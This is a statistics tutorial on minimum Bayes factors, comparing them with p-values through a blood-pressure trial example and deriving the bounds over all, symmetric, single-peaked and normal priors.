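# Minimum Bayes factors: the strongest evidence against a hypothesis over a class of alternatives

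## Bayes factors, p-values and why the alternative needs a prior

A Bayes factor is a number that compares how well two hypotheses predicted a set of data. A minimum Bayes factor is a limit on that number, and statisticians use it to state the strongest evidence a result could provide against a hypothesis such as "this treatment has no effect". For example, a trial compares a blood-pressure drug with a placebo and estimates that the drug lowers pressure by 3.92 mmHg. The estimate has a standard error of 2 mmHg, which is roughly how far such an estimate would stray from the truth by chance. The estimate is therefore 1.96 standard errors from zero and its p-value is 0.05, which most journals would let the investigators call statistically significant, though barely.

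How strongly a trial result counts against the claim that a drug does nothing depends on the rival claim, and "the drug does something" is too vague to give a number. To find a minimum Bayes factor, we consider a whole class of precise rival claims and use the one that makes the data count most heavily against "no effect". The evidence against "no effect" cannot be stronger than this for any rival in the class.

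### What the p-value measures

A point null hypothesis, written H0, is the claim that a parameter equals one exact value, usually zero. The alternative hypothesis, H1, is the claim that the parameter differs from that value. Here the parameter is the drug's true average effect, and H0 is the claim that the drug does nothing. The z-value is the number of standard errors between the estimate and the null value, so the trial has z = 1.96. Most of what follows also applies outside blood pressure research. Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, list mean differences, correlations, odds ratios and hazard ratios among the quantities whose estimates, sometimes after a standard transformation, are close enough to normally distributed around the true value for the same formulas to apply. The approximation can fail in small samples.

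The p-value is the probability, if H0 is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the drug did nothing, one trial in twenty would still produce an estimate 1.96 or more standard errors from zero in either direction. Many readers wrongly conclude from this that H0 has a 5% chance of being true. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar) was the American Statistical Association's attempt to correct this mistake. It adds that a p-value near 0.05 on its own "offers only weak evidence against the null hypothesis".

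A p-value is calculated from H0 alone. A result that is improbable under H0 can be just as improbable under the alternative, and then it gives no reason to favour the alternative. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) uses "surprise" for what a p-value measures and "evidence" for the Bayes factor, and illustrates the difference with coin tosses. Five tosses of a fair coin all come up heads with probability 1/32, which is also the one-tailed p-value. If the alternative is that the coin always lands heads, five heads were certain under it, and the result favours it by 32 to 1. If the alternative is that a person biases the tosses, the paper puts the ratio at only 1.17 to 1, although the p-value is still 0.03.

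### Updating the odds

To bring the alternative in, start with the likelihood of a parameter value: the probability of the observed data if that value is the true one. (For continuous measurements it is a probability density, which makes no difference once one likelihood is divided by another.) Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form if one works with odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other:

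Pr(H0 | data) / Pr(H1 | data) = BF01 × Pr(H0) / Pr(H1)

The Bayes factor BF01 is the probability of the data under H0 divided by their probability under H1. Multiplying the prior odds (the odds before seeing the data) by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds (the odds after). Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, trace the method to the physicist Harold Jeffreys. They say the name apparently came from I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing with reaching the idea independently.

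Suppose the data give BF01 = 1/5. A reader who thinks H0 and H1 equally probable has prior odds of 1, so the posterior odds are 1/5 and the posterior probability of H0 is (1/5) / (1 + 1/5) = 1/6, or 17%. A more sceptical reader who began with a 90% probability for H0 has prior odds of 9. Multiplying by the same Bayes factor gives posterior odds of 9/5 and a posterior probability of 64%.

BF01 has the null in the numerator, so values below 1 are evidence against H0 and values above 1 are evidence for it. Many papers report the reciprocal, BF10, so a BF01 of 1/5 appears there as 5. Writing values below 1 in the form 1/5 is useful because the denominator gives the strength of the evidence against H0.

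People also like to attach words to these numbers. The statisticians Leonhard Held and Manuela Ott use six grades, which Held (2017) sets out in *What's the evidence?* They call the evidence against H0 weak as long as BF01 stays above 1/3, and moderate if it lies between there and 1/10. Below that, the evidence is substantial until BF01 reaches 1/30, strong until it reaches 1/100 and very strong until it reaches 1/300. Anything smaller is decisive.

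These grades are conventions, and other authors use different cutoffs. A BF01 of 1/15 is "substantial" for Held and Ott, "strong" on the scale that Kass and Raftery adapt from Jeffreys, and "positive" on the one they prefer. They describe such categories as rough statements about scientific standards of evidence. Whatever the label, the number measures a change in betting odds. Kass and Raftery also cite an argument that forensic evidence should bring the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1 to be conclusive on its own in a criminal trial, where Jeffreys's scale would suggest 100.

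### One effect size, or many

BF01 is easy to compute when H1 names a single effect size, which is called a simple alternative. The Bayes factor is then a likelihood ratio, the likelihood under H0 divided by the likelihood under H1. If the estimate is normally distributed, the likelihood of an effect d standard errors from zero is proportional to exp(−(z − d)²/2), so it falls quickly as d moves away from the observed z.

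Suppose H1 is the claim that the drug lowers pressure by exactly 6 mmHg, or three standard errors. At z = 1.96 the expression is 0.146 for no effect and 0.582 for a 6 mmHg reduction, so BF01 is 0.25. If H1 is instead a reduction of 10 mmHg, its value falls to 0.0098 and BF01 rises to about 15, in favour of the null, while the p-value is unchanged. BF01 favours the null here because the estimate of 3.92 mmHg fits a 10 mmHg reduction much worse than it fits no effect, although it fits both poorly.

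Hardly anyone tests a drug against one exact rival effect, though. The usual alternative is composite: it covers many effect sizes, each with its own likelihood. To get a single probability for the data under H1, one has to average these likelihoods, and an average needs weights. If the only candidates were 6 and 10 mmHg, with equal weight, the average would be (0.582 + 0.0098)/2 = 0.296, and BF01 would be 0.146/0.296 = 0.49. (Averaging the two Bayes factors instead would give 7.6, which is wrong and lands on the wrong side of 1.)

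In general the weights form a prior distribution g over the parameter θ, describing how plausible each value is if H1 is true. The average is an integral:

Pr(data | H1) = ∫ Pr(data | θ) g(θ) dθ

This quantity is the marginal likelihood of H1. Kass and Raftery also describe it as a predictive probability, the probability that someone who believed H1 with prior g would have assigned to the observed data before the trial. They stress that it is obtained by integrating over the parameter rather than maximising. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test evaluates H1 at the best-fitting effect size, whereas a Bayes factor averages the likelihood over all the effect sizes that g includes, so those that fit the data poorly lower the average.

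### Two different priors

"Prior" refers to two separate choices here. One is the prior probability of H0, which sets the prior odds. The Bayes factor does not need it, as the example of the two readers, with their 17% and 64%, showed. The other is g, which the Bayes factor requires when the alternative is composite.

Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021) retell an old example of Good's that shows the difference, in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*. A subject in a test of extra-sensory perception guesses random digits from 0 to 9 and gets three in a row right. The probability of this by luck alone is 1/1,000, so the Bayes factor for luck against extra-sensory perception is also 1/1,000. Sceptics and believers will never agree on the prior odds, but they can accept the same Bayes factor. A sceptic who starts at a million to one against extra-sensory perception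 would then finish at a thousand to one against.

But the factor of 1,000 holds only if the subject never misses. If extra-sensory perception only raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, it would make three correct guesses 2³ = 8 times as probable, and BF01 would be 1/8. The sceptic and the believer don't have to agree on whether the power exists, but they do have to agree on what it would do if it did. Kass and Raftery call the need for a prior on the parameter under the alternative both good and bad, because it lets an analyst use outside knowledge about the parameter but is a nuisance when there isn't any.

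### The same trial under three priors

How much does g matter for the blood-pressure trial? A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero, which treats benefit and harm as equally likely and small effects as more plausible than large ones. Its width remains open. Let v, the relative prior variance, be the variance of g divided by the squared standard error of the estimate. Under H0 the z-value varies around zero with variance 1, from sampling error alone. Under H1 the true effect varies too, and the variances add, so the z-value has variance 1 + v. Dividing the first normal density by the second gives the formula that Held and colleagues use:

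BF01 = √(1 + v) × exp(−(z²/2) × v/(1 + v))

For z = 1.96, three widths give these results:

| Standard deviation of g | v | BF01 | Probability of H0, from prior odds of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mmHg | 4 | 0.48 | 32% |
| 20 mmHg | 100 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 60 mmHg | 900 | 4.41 | 82% |

With the narrowest prior, the trial is weak evidence against H0, with a Bayes factor of about 1/2.1. With the other two, the same trial is evidence for H0. The results differ because the density under H1 depends on the prior. At z = 1.96 the density is 0.058 under H0 and 0.122, about twice as high, under H1 with the 4 mmHg prior. With the 60 mmHg prior it is only 0.013, because that prior spreads its predictions over very large changes in blood pressure in either direction, and the trial's estimate was modest. Nobody who knew the field would choose the 60 mmHg prior as a description of plausible effects. An analyst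 who wanted to be neutral might still choose it, in the mistaken belief that a very wide prior assumes very little when testing a point null.

As v shrinks to zero, H1 becomes indistinguishable from H0 and BF01 goes to 1. As v grows, BF01 increases without limit, whatever the z-value. With g fixed in mmHg, v also grows with the size of the trial, so the same p-value can come with quite different Bayes factors. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, calculates the v at which the evidence switches from against H0 to for it. At z = 1.96 this is v = 41.58, which in the blood-pressure trial is a prior standard deviation of about 13 mmHg. A prior standard deviation of 12 mmHg would therefore give evidence against the null and one of 14 mmHg would give evidence for it, although both Bayes factors would be too close to 1 to mean much.

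Lovric proves that a crossing of this kind exists for every result with |z| above 1, including every result significant at the 0.05 level. In one example, with 50 observations and z = 2, prior standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.5 give BF01 = 0.83 and 1.47. A heavier-tailed Cauchy prior, at the default scale in two popular software packages, gives about 1.00 for the same data, which favours neither hypothesis. Lovric therefore doubts that Bayes factors for point nulls are suitable default measures of evidence, and points out that everyone who tests the same null on the same data gets the same p-value.

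One reply is that different priors encode different hypotheses, as *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) puts it. On this view, Lovric's two analysts tested different things. One compared "no effect" with "a smallish effect" and the other compared it with "an effect that could easily be large", so it would be odd if their answers agreed. This seems logically right and removes the apparent paradox, but it helps less in practice. An investigator whose theory is only that "the drug does something" has no grounds for choosing between these hypotheses, and a reader who sees a single Bayes factor in a published paper cannot tell how much it depends on that choice.

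The Bayes factor often varies less with the prior than it does in the table. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of reform in statistical inference, gives an example with p = 0.034 in which raising the prior's standard deviation from 0.2 to 1.0 lowers the Bayes factor in favour of the alternative from 2.6 to 1.3. Both values are weak evidence, weaker than most people would guess from the p-value.

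A wide enough prior can make the blood-pressure trial favour the null by any margin, but the evidence against the null is limited. No prior of any shape, normal or otherwise, can bring BF01 below exp(−z²/2), which is 0.146, or about 1/6.8, for z = 1.96.

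## The smallest Bayes factor over all, symmetric and single-peaked alternatives

The limit of 1/6.8 for the blood-pressure trial covers every possible prior under the alternative, including some that nobody would seriously propose. If g must be symmetric about zero, so that a benefit and a harm of the same size are equally likely, the limit rises to about 1/3.4. If g must also have a single peak at zero, the limit rises to about 1/2.4. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage published bounds of this kind in 1963, in an article introducing Bayesian statistics to psychologists. Berger and Sellke (1987) extended them in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* and proved most of the results below.

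### Definition and basic properties

Let f(x | θ) be the likelihood of the parameter value θ for data x, let θ0 be the null value, and let m_g(x) be the marginal likelihood of H1 under the prior g. The minimum Bayes factor over a class of priors G is

minBF01(G) = inf BF01 = f(x | θ0) / sup m_g(x)

where g runs over all the priors in G. The infimum (inf) and supremum (sup) are careful versions of the minimum and maximum, for classes whose members come as close as one likes to the best value without reaching it. The numerator is the same for every g, so the problem is to find the prior under which H1 would have predicted the data best.

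One can find that prior only after seeing the data. Pawel, Ly and Wagenmakers (2022) use the same definition in *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* and call the prior "cherry-picked". The minimum is a lower bound on the Bayes factors of everyone whose prior belongs to G, even if they agree on nothing else, but because the prior is chosen after the data are seen, it is usually not the Bayes factor of anyone who settled on a prior before the trial.

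Bayes' theorem turns this into a limit on the posterior probability of the null. If π0 is the prior probability of H0, then

Pr(H0 | x) ≥ 1 / [1 + ((1 − π0)/π0) × (1/minBF01(G))]

With π0 = 1/2, the right-hand side is minBF01/(1 + minBF01). In the trial, the minimum is 0.146, so the posterior probability of H0 is at least 0.128. For a sceptic who starts with π0 = 0.9, it is at least 0.57.

Enlarging G either lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged, because the supremum is then taken over all the old candidates and some new ones. This is why the three limits for the trial come in the order they do. A larger class covers the opinions of more readers, but the limit it gives them is less restrictive.

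The bound also never exceeds 1 if G contains priors concentrated arbitrarily close to the null value. Under such a prior, H1 makes almost the same predictions as H0, so m_g(x) is almost f(x | θ0) and BF01 is almost 1. Suppose the blood-pressure trial had produced an estimate of exactly zero. Any prior on non-zero effects would then give a Bayes factor above 1, in favour of the null, but the minimum over the class would still be 1. This kind of minimum Bayes factor can therefore measure evidence against H0 but not for it. Pawel and colleagues describe this as a drawback of specifying only a class of priors.

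*Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) instead uses priors based on training samples (small sets of observations, real or imaginary, that turn a vague prior into a usable one), partly to avoid priors that put all their probability on one point. For a normal mean, its bound is the Bayes factor under a normal prior with the variance of a single observation (v = n in the earlier formula for normal priors). With 50 observations and z = 1.96, the bound is 1.09. If the class included priors concentrated arbitrarily close to the null value, the bound could not exceed 1.

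### All distributions

Start with no restriction on g at all. The marginal likelihood is a weighted average of the likelihoods f(x | θ), and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry. The largest entry is the likelihood at θ̂, the maximum likelihood estimate, which is by definition the parameter value that makes the data most probable. So for any g

m_g(x) = ∫ f(x | θ) g(θ) dθ ≤ f(x | θ̂) ∫ g(θ) dθ = f(x | θ̂)

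and a prior that puts all its mass on θ̂ reaches the upper limit. This proves that

minBF01(all) = f(x | θ0) / f(x | θ̂)

Berger and Sellke give this as their Theorem 1 and credit it to Edwards, Lindman and Savage.

For a normally distributed estimate, the expression used earlier for an effect of d standard errors, exp(−(z − d)²/2), equals 1 at its peak, d = z, and exp(−z²/2) at d = 0. Dividing gives the formula:

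minBF01(all) = exp(−z²/2)

In the blood-pressure trial, the Bayes factor is smallest, at 0.146, for the alternative that the drug lowers pressure by exactly 3.92 mmHg, the reduction the investigators observed.

The argument doesn't depend on the normal distribution. In the earlier coin example, five heads in a row gave a Bayes factor of 1/32 when the alternative was that the coin always lands heads. That alternative is the maximum likelihood estimate, so 1/32 was the minimum over all priors. The 1/1,000 in Good's example of extra-sensory perception is also the minimum, for the same reason, since the alternative there was a subject who never misses.

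The smallest Bayes factor over all alternatives can also be used outside Bayesian statistics. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test uses the same ratio, f(x | θ0)/f(x | θ̂), and −2 times its logarithm is z². Pawel and colleagues point out that R. A. Fisher, who founded much of modern significance testing, proposed judging parameter values by how their likelihood compares with the maximum. Fisher called values with a ratio below 1/15 "open to grave suspicion". In the trial, the ratio for "no effect" is 1/6.8, which is above that threshold.

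The null values θ0 for which the minimum Bayes factor is at least k form an interval around the estimate, extending √(−2 log k) standard errors to each side. For k = 1/8, which the statistician Richard Royall favoured, this is 2.04 standard errors, so the trial gives an interval from −0.16 to 8.00 mmHg, which just includes zero. Royall's interpretation, quoted by Pawel and colleagues, is that for any value inside the interval, no other parameter value is better supported "by a factor as large as 8". The usual 95% confidence interval, here 0 to 7.84 mmHg, corresponds to k = 1/6.8.

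Edwards, Lindman and Savage thought it "perhaps appropriate" to compare the bound with a one-tailed test, which counts only results in one direction, because their best-fitting prior has all its mass on one side of the null value. A one-tailed p-value of 0.05 corresponds to z = 1.645, so the bound is exp(−1.645²/2), or 0.26, rather than 0.146. Pratt (1987) quotes the passage in *Comment*, a reply to Berger and Sellke in the same journal issue. The passage gives bounds of 0.26, 0.066 and 0.0085 for one-tailed p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001.

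Held (2010), in *A nomogram for P values*, converts a p-value to a minimum Bayes factor by finding the z-value that would give that p in a one-tailed test and computing exp(−z²/2). With even prior odds, the null hypothesis then has a posterior probability of at least 20.5% at p = 0.05, 6.3% at p = 0.01 and 0.8% at p = 0.001. Held adds that other statisticians use the two-tailed z-value, which makes the minimum "slightly" smaller, but at p = 0.05 it falls from 0.26 to 0.15, a larger change than "slightly" suggests.

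Everyone uses the same function of z for the bound, but they differ over which p-value to print next to it. For the blood-pressure trial z is 1.96, and the lowest Bayes factor any prior can give is 0.146, whether the investigators report a two-sided p of 0.05 or a one-tailed p of 0.025. A reader who sees "p = 0.05, two-sided" and inserts z = 1.645 gets 0.26, which is not the minimum over all priors for that trial, because the alternative of exactly 3.92 mmHg gives 0.146. The 0.26 happens to be not far from the minimum over symmetric priors.

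### Symmetric distributions

A prior concentrated on a benefit of 3.92 mmHg excludes every harmful effect in advance, even though a two-sided test allows for harm. Requiring g to be symmetric around the null value fixes this by making an increase of any size as plausible as a decrease of the same size. Berger and Sellke think any "objective" analysis will include some assumption like this, since an asymmetric prior favours particular alternative values.

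The symmetric prior that gives the smallest Bayes factor is easy to find because every symmetric prior is a mixture of two-point priors. One can draw an effect from any prior symmetric about the null value θ0 by first drawing a distance a from some distribution h, then tossing a fair coin to choose between θ0 + a and θ0 − a. Once a is fixed, each of these two values has half the mass, so the prior is a mixture of such pairs with weights given by h.

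The marginal likelihood is linear in g, meaning that if one mixes two priors in the proportions 30 to 70, their marginal likelihoods mix in the same proportions. So

m_g(x) = ∫ m_a(x) h(a) da, with m_a(x) = ½ f(x | θ0 + a) + ½ f(x | θ0 − a)

This is again a weighted average, now of the marginal likelihoods of the two-point priors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The best two-point prior therefore gives a marginal likelihood at least as large as that of any symmetric prior. Since it is itself symmetric, it gives the minimum Bayes factor for the whole class (Berger and Sellke's Theorem 3). We can therefore find the minimum by searching over a single number, a, instead of over all symmetric distributions.

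For a normal estimate, measure that distance in standard errors and call it d. The likelihood at +d, relative to the null, is exp(zd − d²/2), and at −d it is exp(−zd − d²/2). Averaging the two and inverting gives

BF01 = exp(d²/2) / cosh(zd)

where cosh(y) is the average of e^y and e^(−y). Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition d = z × tanh(zd), tanh being the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. If |z| is 1 or less, the only solution is d = 0, and the minimum Bayes factor is 1. The reason is that cosh(y) is never larger than exp(y²/2), so BF01 is at least exp(d²(1 − z²)/2), which cannot be below 1 when |z| ≤ 1. An estimate within one standard error of the null value is therefore evidence for H0 under every symmetric prior that actually puts its mass on non-zero effects.

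When |z| exceeds 1 there is a solution away from zero, and for moderately large z it lies almost exactly at the estimate. In the trial it is d = 1.958, or 3.916 mmHg in each direction, against an estimate of 3.92. Taking d = z gives a very good approximation,

minBF01(symmetric) ≈ 2 exp(−z²/2)

which is twice the bound over all priors. The factor of 2 is easy to account for. Half of the prior's mass now sits on a drug that raises blood pressure by 3.9 mmHg, and under that hypothesis the trial's result is about 2,000 times less probable than under a 3.9 mmHg reduction. That half contributes essentially nothing to the average. For z = 1.96 the minimum is 0.293, or 1/3.4, and with even prior odds the null keeps a probability of at least 0.227.

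Berger and Sellke calculate that, for this class, getting the posterior probability of H0 down to 0.05, the same as the p-value, would require starting with a probability of only 0.15 for H0 and then choosing the symmetric prior that most favours H1. They say that nobody would tolerate such bias in a Bayesian analysis, yet an experimenter can reject H0 at p = 0.05 without appearing biased.

The value 2 exp(−z²/2) also appears in the literature as the minimum over *all* priors. Held describes it this way in the 2017 talk that set out the six grades of evidence, and adds that the minimum is half as large if the direction of the effect is known. Both descriptions are correct because they use different data. A two-sided p-value depends only on the size of z, not its sign. If only the size is known, the likelihood of an effect d is the sum of the chances of seeing z and −z, and the resulting Bayes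 factor is exactly the one for the two-point prior above. Discarding the sign and allowing any prior therefore gives the same minimum as keeping the sign and requiring a symmetric prior. A reader comparing published values for "p = 0.05, all priors" should expect to find 1/6.8, 1/3.4 and, from the one-tailed variant, 1/3.9.

Berger and Sellke use the version without signs to interpret the bound in terms of frequencies. They imagine an astronomer who looks back over many old tests in which the truth eventually became known, and finds that half of the null hypotheses were true. The astronomer keeps only the tests with a z-value between 1.96 and 2 in either direction. A true null produces such a result with probability 0.0044. A real effect produces it with probability at most 0.016, a maximum reached when the effect is about 1.98 standard errors. Hence at least 0.0044/(0.0044 + 0.016), or 22%,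 of the selected tests had a true null, whatever the sizes of the real effects. This figure still depends on half of the original nulls being true.

### Single-peaked symmetric distributions

The best two-point prior gives the drug an effect of 3.9 mmHg in one direction or the other and rules out 3 or 5 mmHg. This oddity disappears if the density of g must be symmetric and never increase with distance from the null value. Such a prior is called a local alternative. It makes small effects at least as plausible as large ones, and Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote that the requirement "seems very safe for many problems".

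The mixture argument also works here, with uniform distributions as the building blocks. If a symmetric, single-peaked density centred on zero is cut into thin horizontal slices, each slice is a rectangle, which corresponds to a uniform distribution on an interval from −K to K. The density is a weighted sum of these uniforms. Because the marginal likelihood is linear in the prior, no prior in the class gives a smaller Bayes factor than the best uniform prior. This is Theorem 5 in Berger and Sellke, and it again leaves one number to find, the half-width K.

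Let K be in standard errors, let φ be the standard normal density and let Φ be its cumulative distribution function. The marginal density of z under the uniform prior is the average height of the likelihood over the interval:

m_K = [Φ(K − z) − Φ(−(K + z))] / (2K)

Widening the interval a little adds a thin strip at each end. This raises the average as long as the likelihood in the two new strips, taken together, is higher on average than the likelihood already inside. At the best width the two are equal, which gives the equation for K:

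K × [φ(K + z) + φ(K − z)] = Φ(K − z) − Φ(−(K + z))

Putting this back into m_K gives the bound for |z| > 1:

minBF01(single-peaked) = 2φ(z) / [φ(K + z) + φ(K − z)]

For |z| ≤ 1 the bound is 1, since it was already 1 for the larger class of symmetric priors.

The equation has no closed-form solution, but Berger and Sellke supply a quick iteration for z of about 1.645 or more. Start at K = z and repeatedly replace K by

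z + √(2 log(K/Φ(K − z)) − 1.838)

For z = 1.96 the successive values are 2.906, 2.781 and 2.778, after which the third decimal stays the same. The half-width of 2.778 standard errors is 5.56 mmHg. With φ(1.96) = 0.0584 and φ(0.818) = 0.2856 (the term φ(K + z) is negligible), the minimum Bayes factor is 0.409, or about 1/2.44. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of the null is at least 0.290.

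Other widths show how the minimum arises:

| Uniform prior on the effect | BF01 at z = 1.96 |
|---|---|
| −2 to 2 mmHg | 0.70 |
| −5.56 to 5.56 mmHg | 0.41 |
| −10 to 10 mmHg | 0.59 |
| −20 to 20 mmHg | 1.17 |

The narrowest prior excludes the estimate of 3.92 mmHg, and the widest puts most of its mass on effects that fit the trial badly. The prior that gives the smallest Bayes factor extends somewhat past the estimate, because effects of 4 or 5 mmHg still fit well. Normal priors centred on zero are also symmetric and single-peaked, so none can give a Bayes factor below 0.409 for this trial.

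Pratt saw "little major news" in Berger and Sellke's paper beyond what was known by 1963, which seems fair about the ideas but a little unfair about the mathematics. Edwards, Lindman and Savage had already considered a single point, then a symmetric pair of points, then a symmetric density with one peak. But they declined to present the single-peaked results separately because they considered them too similar to the ones for normal priors. Berger and Sellke's paper contains the reduction to uniform priors, the equation for K, and theorems on how each bound behaves as z grows.

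### How the bounds compare with the p-value

At p = 0.05 and even prior odds, the lowest possible posterior probability of H0 is 2.6 times the p-value if g can be anything, 4.5 times if g is symmetric and 5.8 times if it is also single-peaked. At p = 0.001 the multiples are 4.4, 8.8 and 18. As the evidence gets stronger, the difference between this minimum and the p-value shrinks, but their ratio grows.

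Berger and Sellke found a simple pattern in this. Over all priors, and over symmetric priors, the lowest posterior probability is roughly proportional to p × z. Over single-peaked priors it is closer to p × z². They report these ratios:

| p-value | z | All priors, divided by pz | Symmetric, divided by pz | Single-peaked, divided by pz² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.645 | 1.25 | 2.07 | 1.44 |
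| 0.05 | 1.960 | 1.30 | 2.31 | 1.51 |
| 0.01 | 2.576 | 1.36 | 2.62 | 1.64 |
| 0.001 | 3.291 | 1.35 | 2.68 | 1.66 |

Their Theorems 2, 4 and 7 give the limits as z goes to infinity. For all priors, the ratio tends to √(π/2), about 1.253, and is above that limit whenever z exceeds 1.68. For symmetric priors, it tends to √(2π), about 2.507, and is above that limit whenever z exceeds 2.28. For single-peaked priors, it is above 1 for every positive z and tends to 1, but so slowly that it is still rising at p = 0.001.

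The limits follow from a standard approximation to the tail of the normal distribution, p ≈ 2φ(z)/z for large z. Since exp(−z²/2) equals √(2π) × φ(z), it is about √(π/2) × pz, and requiring symmetry doubles this. In the single-peaked case, the best interval extends only a little past z, relative to its width, and contains nearly all of the likelihood. The average height of the likelihood over the interval is therefore about 1/(2z), so the minimum Bayes factor is about 2zφ(z), or pz².

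Berger and Sellke explain that the p-value is much smaller than the minimum Bayes factor, which is already as unfair to the null as the class permits, because the two calculations treat different things as the data. Suppose the blood-pressure investigators had disclosed only that their z-value was at least 1.96 in one direction or the other. The probability of this is 0.05 under H0 and practically 1 under an alternative with enormous effects, since nearly any result would qualify. The minimum Bayes factor for that vague report is therefore 0.05/1, which is the p-value, for all three classes. But the investigators reported z = 1.96, and that particular value is very improbable under an alternative with enormous effects. Once the exact result is known, the probability of more extreme results under H1 no longer counts as support for H1.

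The size of the gap also depends on the assumption of a normal distribution. Berger and Sellke give a counterexample with a single observation from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that very distant observations are fairly common. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 then corresponds to an observation 12.7 units from the null value. The minimum Bayes factor over single-peaked symmetric priors is 0.069, not far above the p-value, and the two converge as the observation moves further out. Over all priors the minimum is 1/(1 + 12.7²), or about 1/162, well below the p-value. But under any prior fixed in advance, the Bayes factor for a Cauchy observation goes back towards 1 as the observation becomes more extreme. Berger and Sellke therefore distrust the bound in this example and do not take its agreement with the p-value as support for either.

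For normal estimates, Berger and Sellke offer a rule of thumb, based on the single-peaked bound, that the minimum Bayes factor at z is fairly close to the two-sided p-value at z − 1. At z = 3, for instance, the bound is 0.042 and the p-value for z = 2 is 0.046. The match is looser at z = 2, where the bound is 0.38 and the p-value for z = 1 is 0.32. Many researchers treat two standard errors as significant evidence against H0 and three as highly significant. Berger and Sellke would raise each threshold by one, so that one standard error is no evidence, two is mild evidence, three is significant and four is highly significant. They add that even this may overstate the evidence against H0.

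## Closed forms when the alternative has a normal prior

Finding the single-peaked bound takes a numerical search for the half-width K, but if the prior is normal, calculus gives a formula. This section makes two normality assumptions. The first, which all the formulas in z so far have relied on, is that sampling error makes the estimate normally distributed around the true effect. The second is that the prior g, which describes which effects are plausible if H1 is true, is also normal. The bounds for all, symmetric and single-peaked priors did not need the second assumption.

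### A prior centred on the null value

Let δ be the true effect in standard errors. Given δ, the z-value is normal with mean δ and variance 1. Under H1, δ is itself normal with mean 0 and variance v. The marginal likelihood of H1 is the average of the first density over the second:

m(z) = ∫ φ(z − δ) × φ(δ/√v)/√v dδ

Apart from the factor −½, the exponent in the integrand is (z − δ)² + δ²/v. Completing the square in δ turns this into

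((1 + v)/v) × (δ − vz/(1 + v))² + z²/(1 + v)

Only the first term contains δ, and it integrates to a constant. What remains is the density of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 + v:

m(z) = exp(−z²/(2(1 + v))) / √(2π(1 + v))

Dividing the density under H0, exp(−z²/2)/√(2π), by this gives the formula used earlier for the blood-pressure trial:

BF01 = √(1 + v) × exp(−(z²/2) × v/(1 + v))

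To find the smallest value, write w = 1 + v and take logarithms. Since v/(1 + v) = 1 − 1/w,

log BF01 = ½ log w − (z²/2)(1 − 1/w)

and the derivative with respect to w is

1/(2w) − z²/(2w²) = (w − z²)/(2w²)

This is negative when w is below z² and positive when it is above, so BF01 has a single minimum, at 1 + v = z². Substituting z² for 1 + v gives

minBF01(centred normal) = z × exp(−(z² − 1)/2) for z > 1

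with z standing for its absolute value. If z is 1 or less, the derivative is never negative in the permitted range, because w cannot fall below 1. The minimum is then at v = 0, where BF01 = 1. Berger and Sellke state this result as their Theorem 8 and credit it to Edwards, Lindman and Savage's 1963 article.

Under H1 the z-value varies around zero with variance 1 + v, so z² is 1 + v on average. When there is only one z-value, the variance that makes it most probable is z², which gives the condition 1 + v = z².

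For the blood-pressure trial, z² = 3.84, so the best v is 2.84, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 1.69 standard errors, or 3.37 mmHg. The minimum Bayes factor is 1.96 × exp(−1.42) = 0.473, about 1/2.1. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of H0 is therefore at least 0.32. On the six-grade scale given earlier, the trial is at most weak evidence against "no effect" for anyone whose prior is a normal distribution centred on zero. Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, gives the reciprocal of this bound, a maximum Bayes factor against the null of exp(z²/2)/(z√e). The paper prints 2.01 for z = 1.96, but the formula gives 2.11, so the printed value is apparently a slip.

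### Why very narrow and very wide priors give larger Bayes factors

BF01 is the product of two factors, and they move in opposite directions as the prior widens. At z = 1.96 they are:

| Standard deviation of g | √(1 + v) | Exponential factor | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mmHg | 1.03 | 0.893 | 0.92 |
| 2 mmHg | 1.41 | 0.383 | 0.54 |
| 3.37 mmHg | 1.96 | 0.242 | 0.47 |
| 6 mmHg | 3.16 | 0.178 | 0.56 |
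| 60 mmHg | 30.0 | 0.147 | 4.41 |

The exponential factor measures how much better H1 accommodates a z-value away from zero. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 mmHg, H1 is still almost indistinguishable from H0. Widening the prior at first strengthens the evidence against H0. But the exponential factor can never fall below exp(−z²/2), which is 0.146 here, and it is nearly that low by the time the standard deviation is 10 mmHg. The square root penalizes H1 for spreading its predictions over more possible results, and it keeps rising without limit after the fit has almost stopped improving.

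For wide priors, BF01 is close to exp(−z²/2) times the prior standard deviation measured in standard errors, so doubling the width roughly doubles the Bayes factor. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, use this approximation to argue that no choice of width is objective. They call it "ridiculous" to let the width grow without limit in the hope of making the prior uninformative.

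The curve is fairly flat near its minimum. Any standard deviation from 2 to 6 mmHg gives a Bayes factor between 0.47 and 0.57, so an analyst who fixed the standard deviation before the trial could be far from the best value and still get a Bayes factor close to the bound. Sellke considers a centred normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.73 standard errors, chosen so that a test at the 0.05 level has an average power of one half, where power is the probability of a significant result when H0 is false. That prior gives a Bayes factor of 1/1.9 at p = 0.05 (the bound is 1/2.1), 1/6.4 at p = 0.01 (the bound is 1/6.5) and 1/40.7 at p = 0.001 (the bound is 1/41.4).

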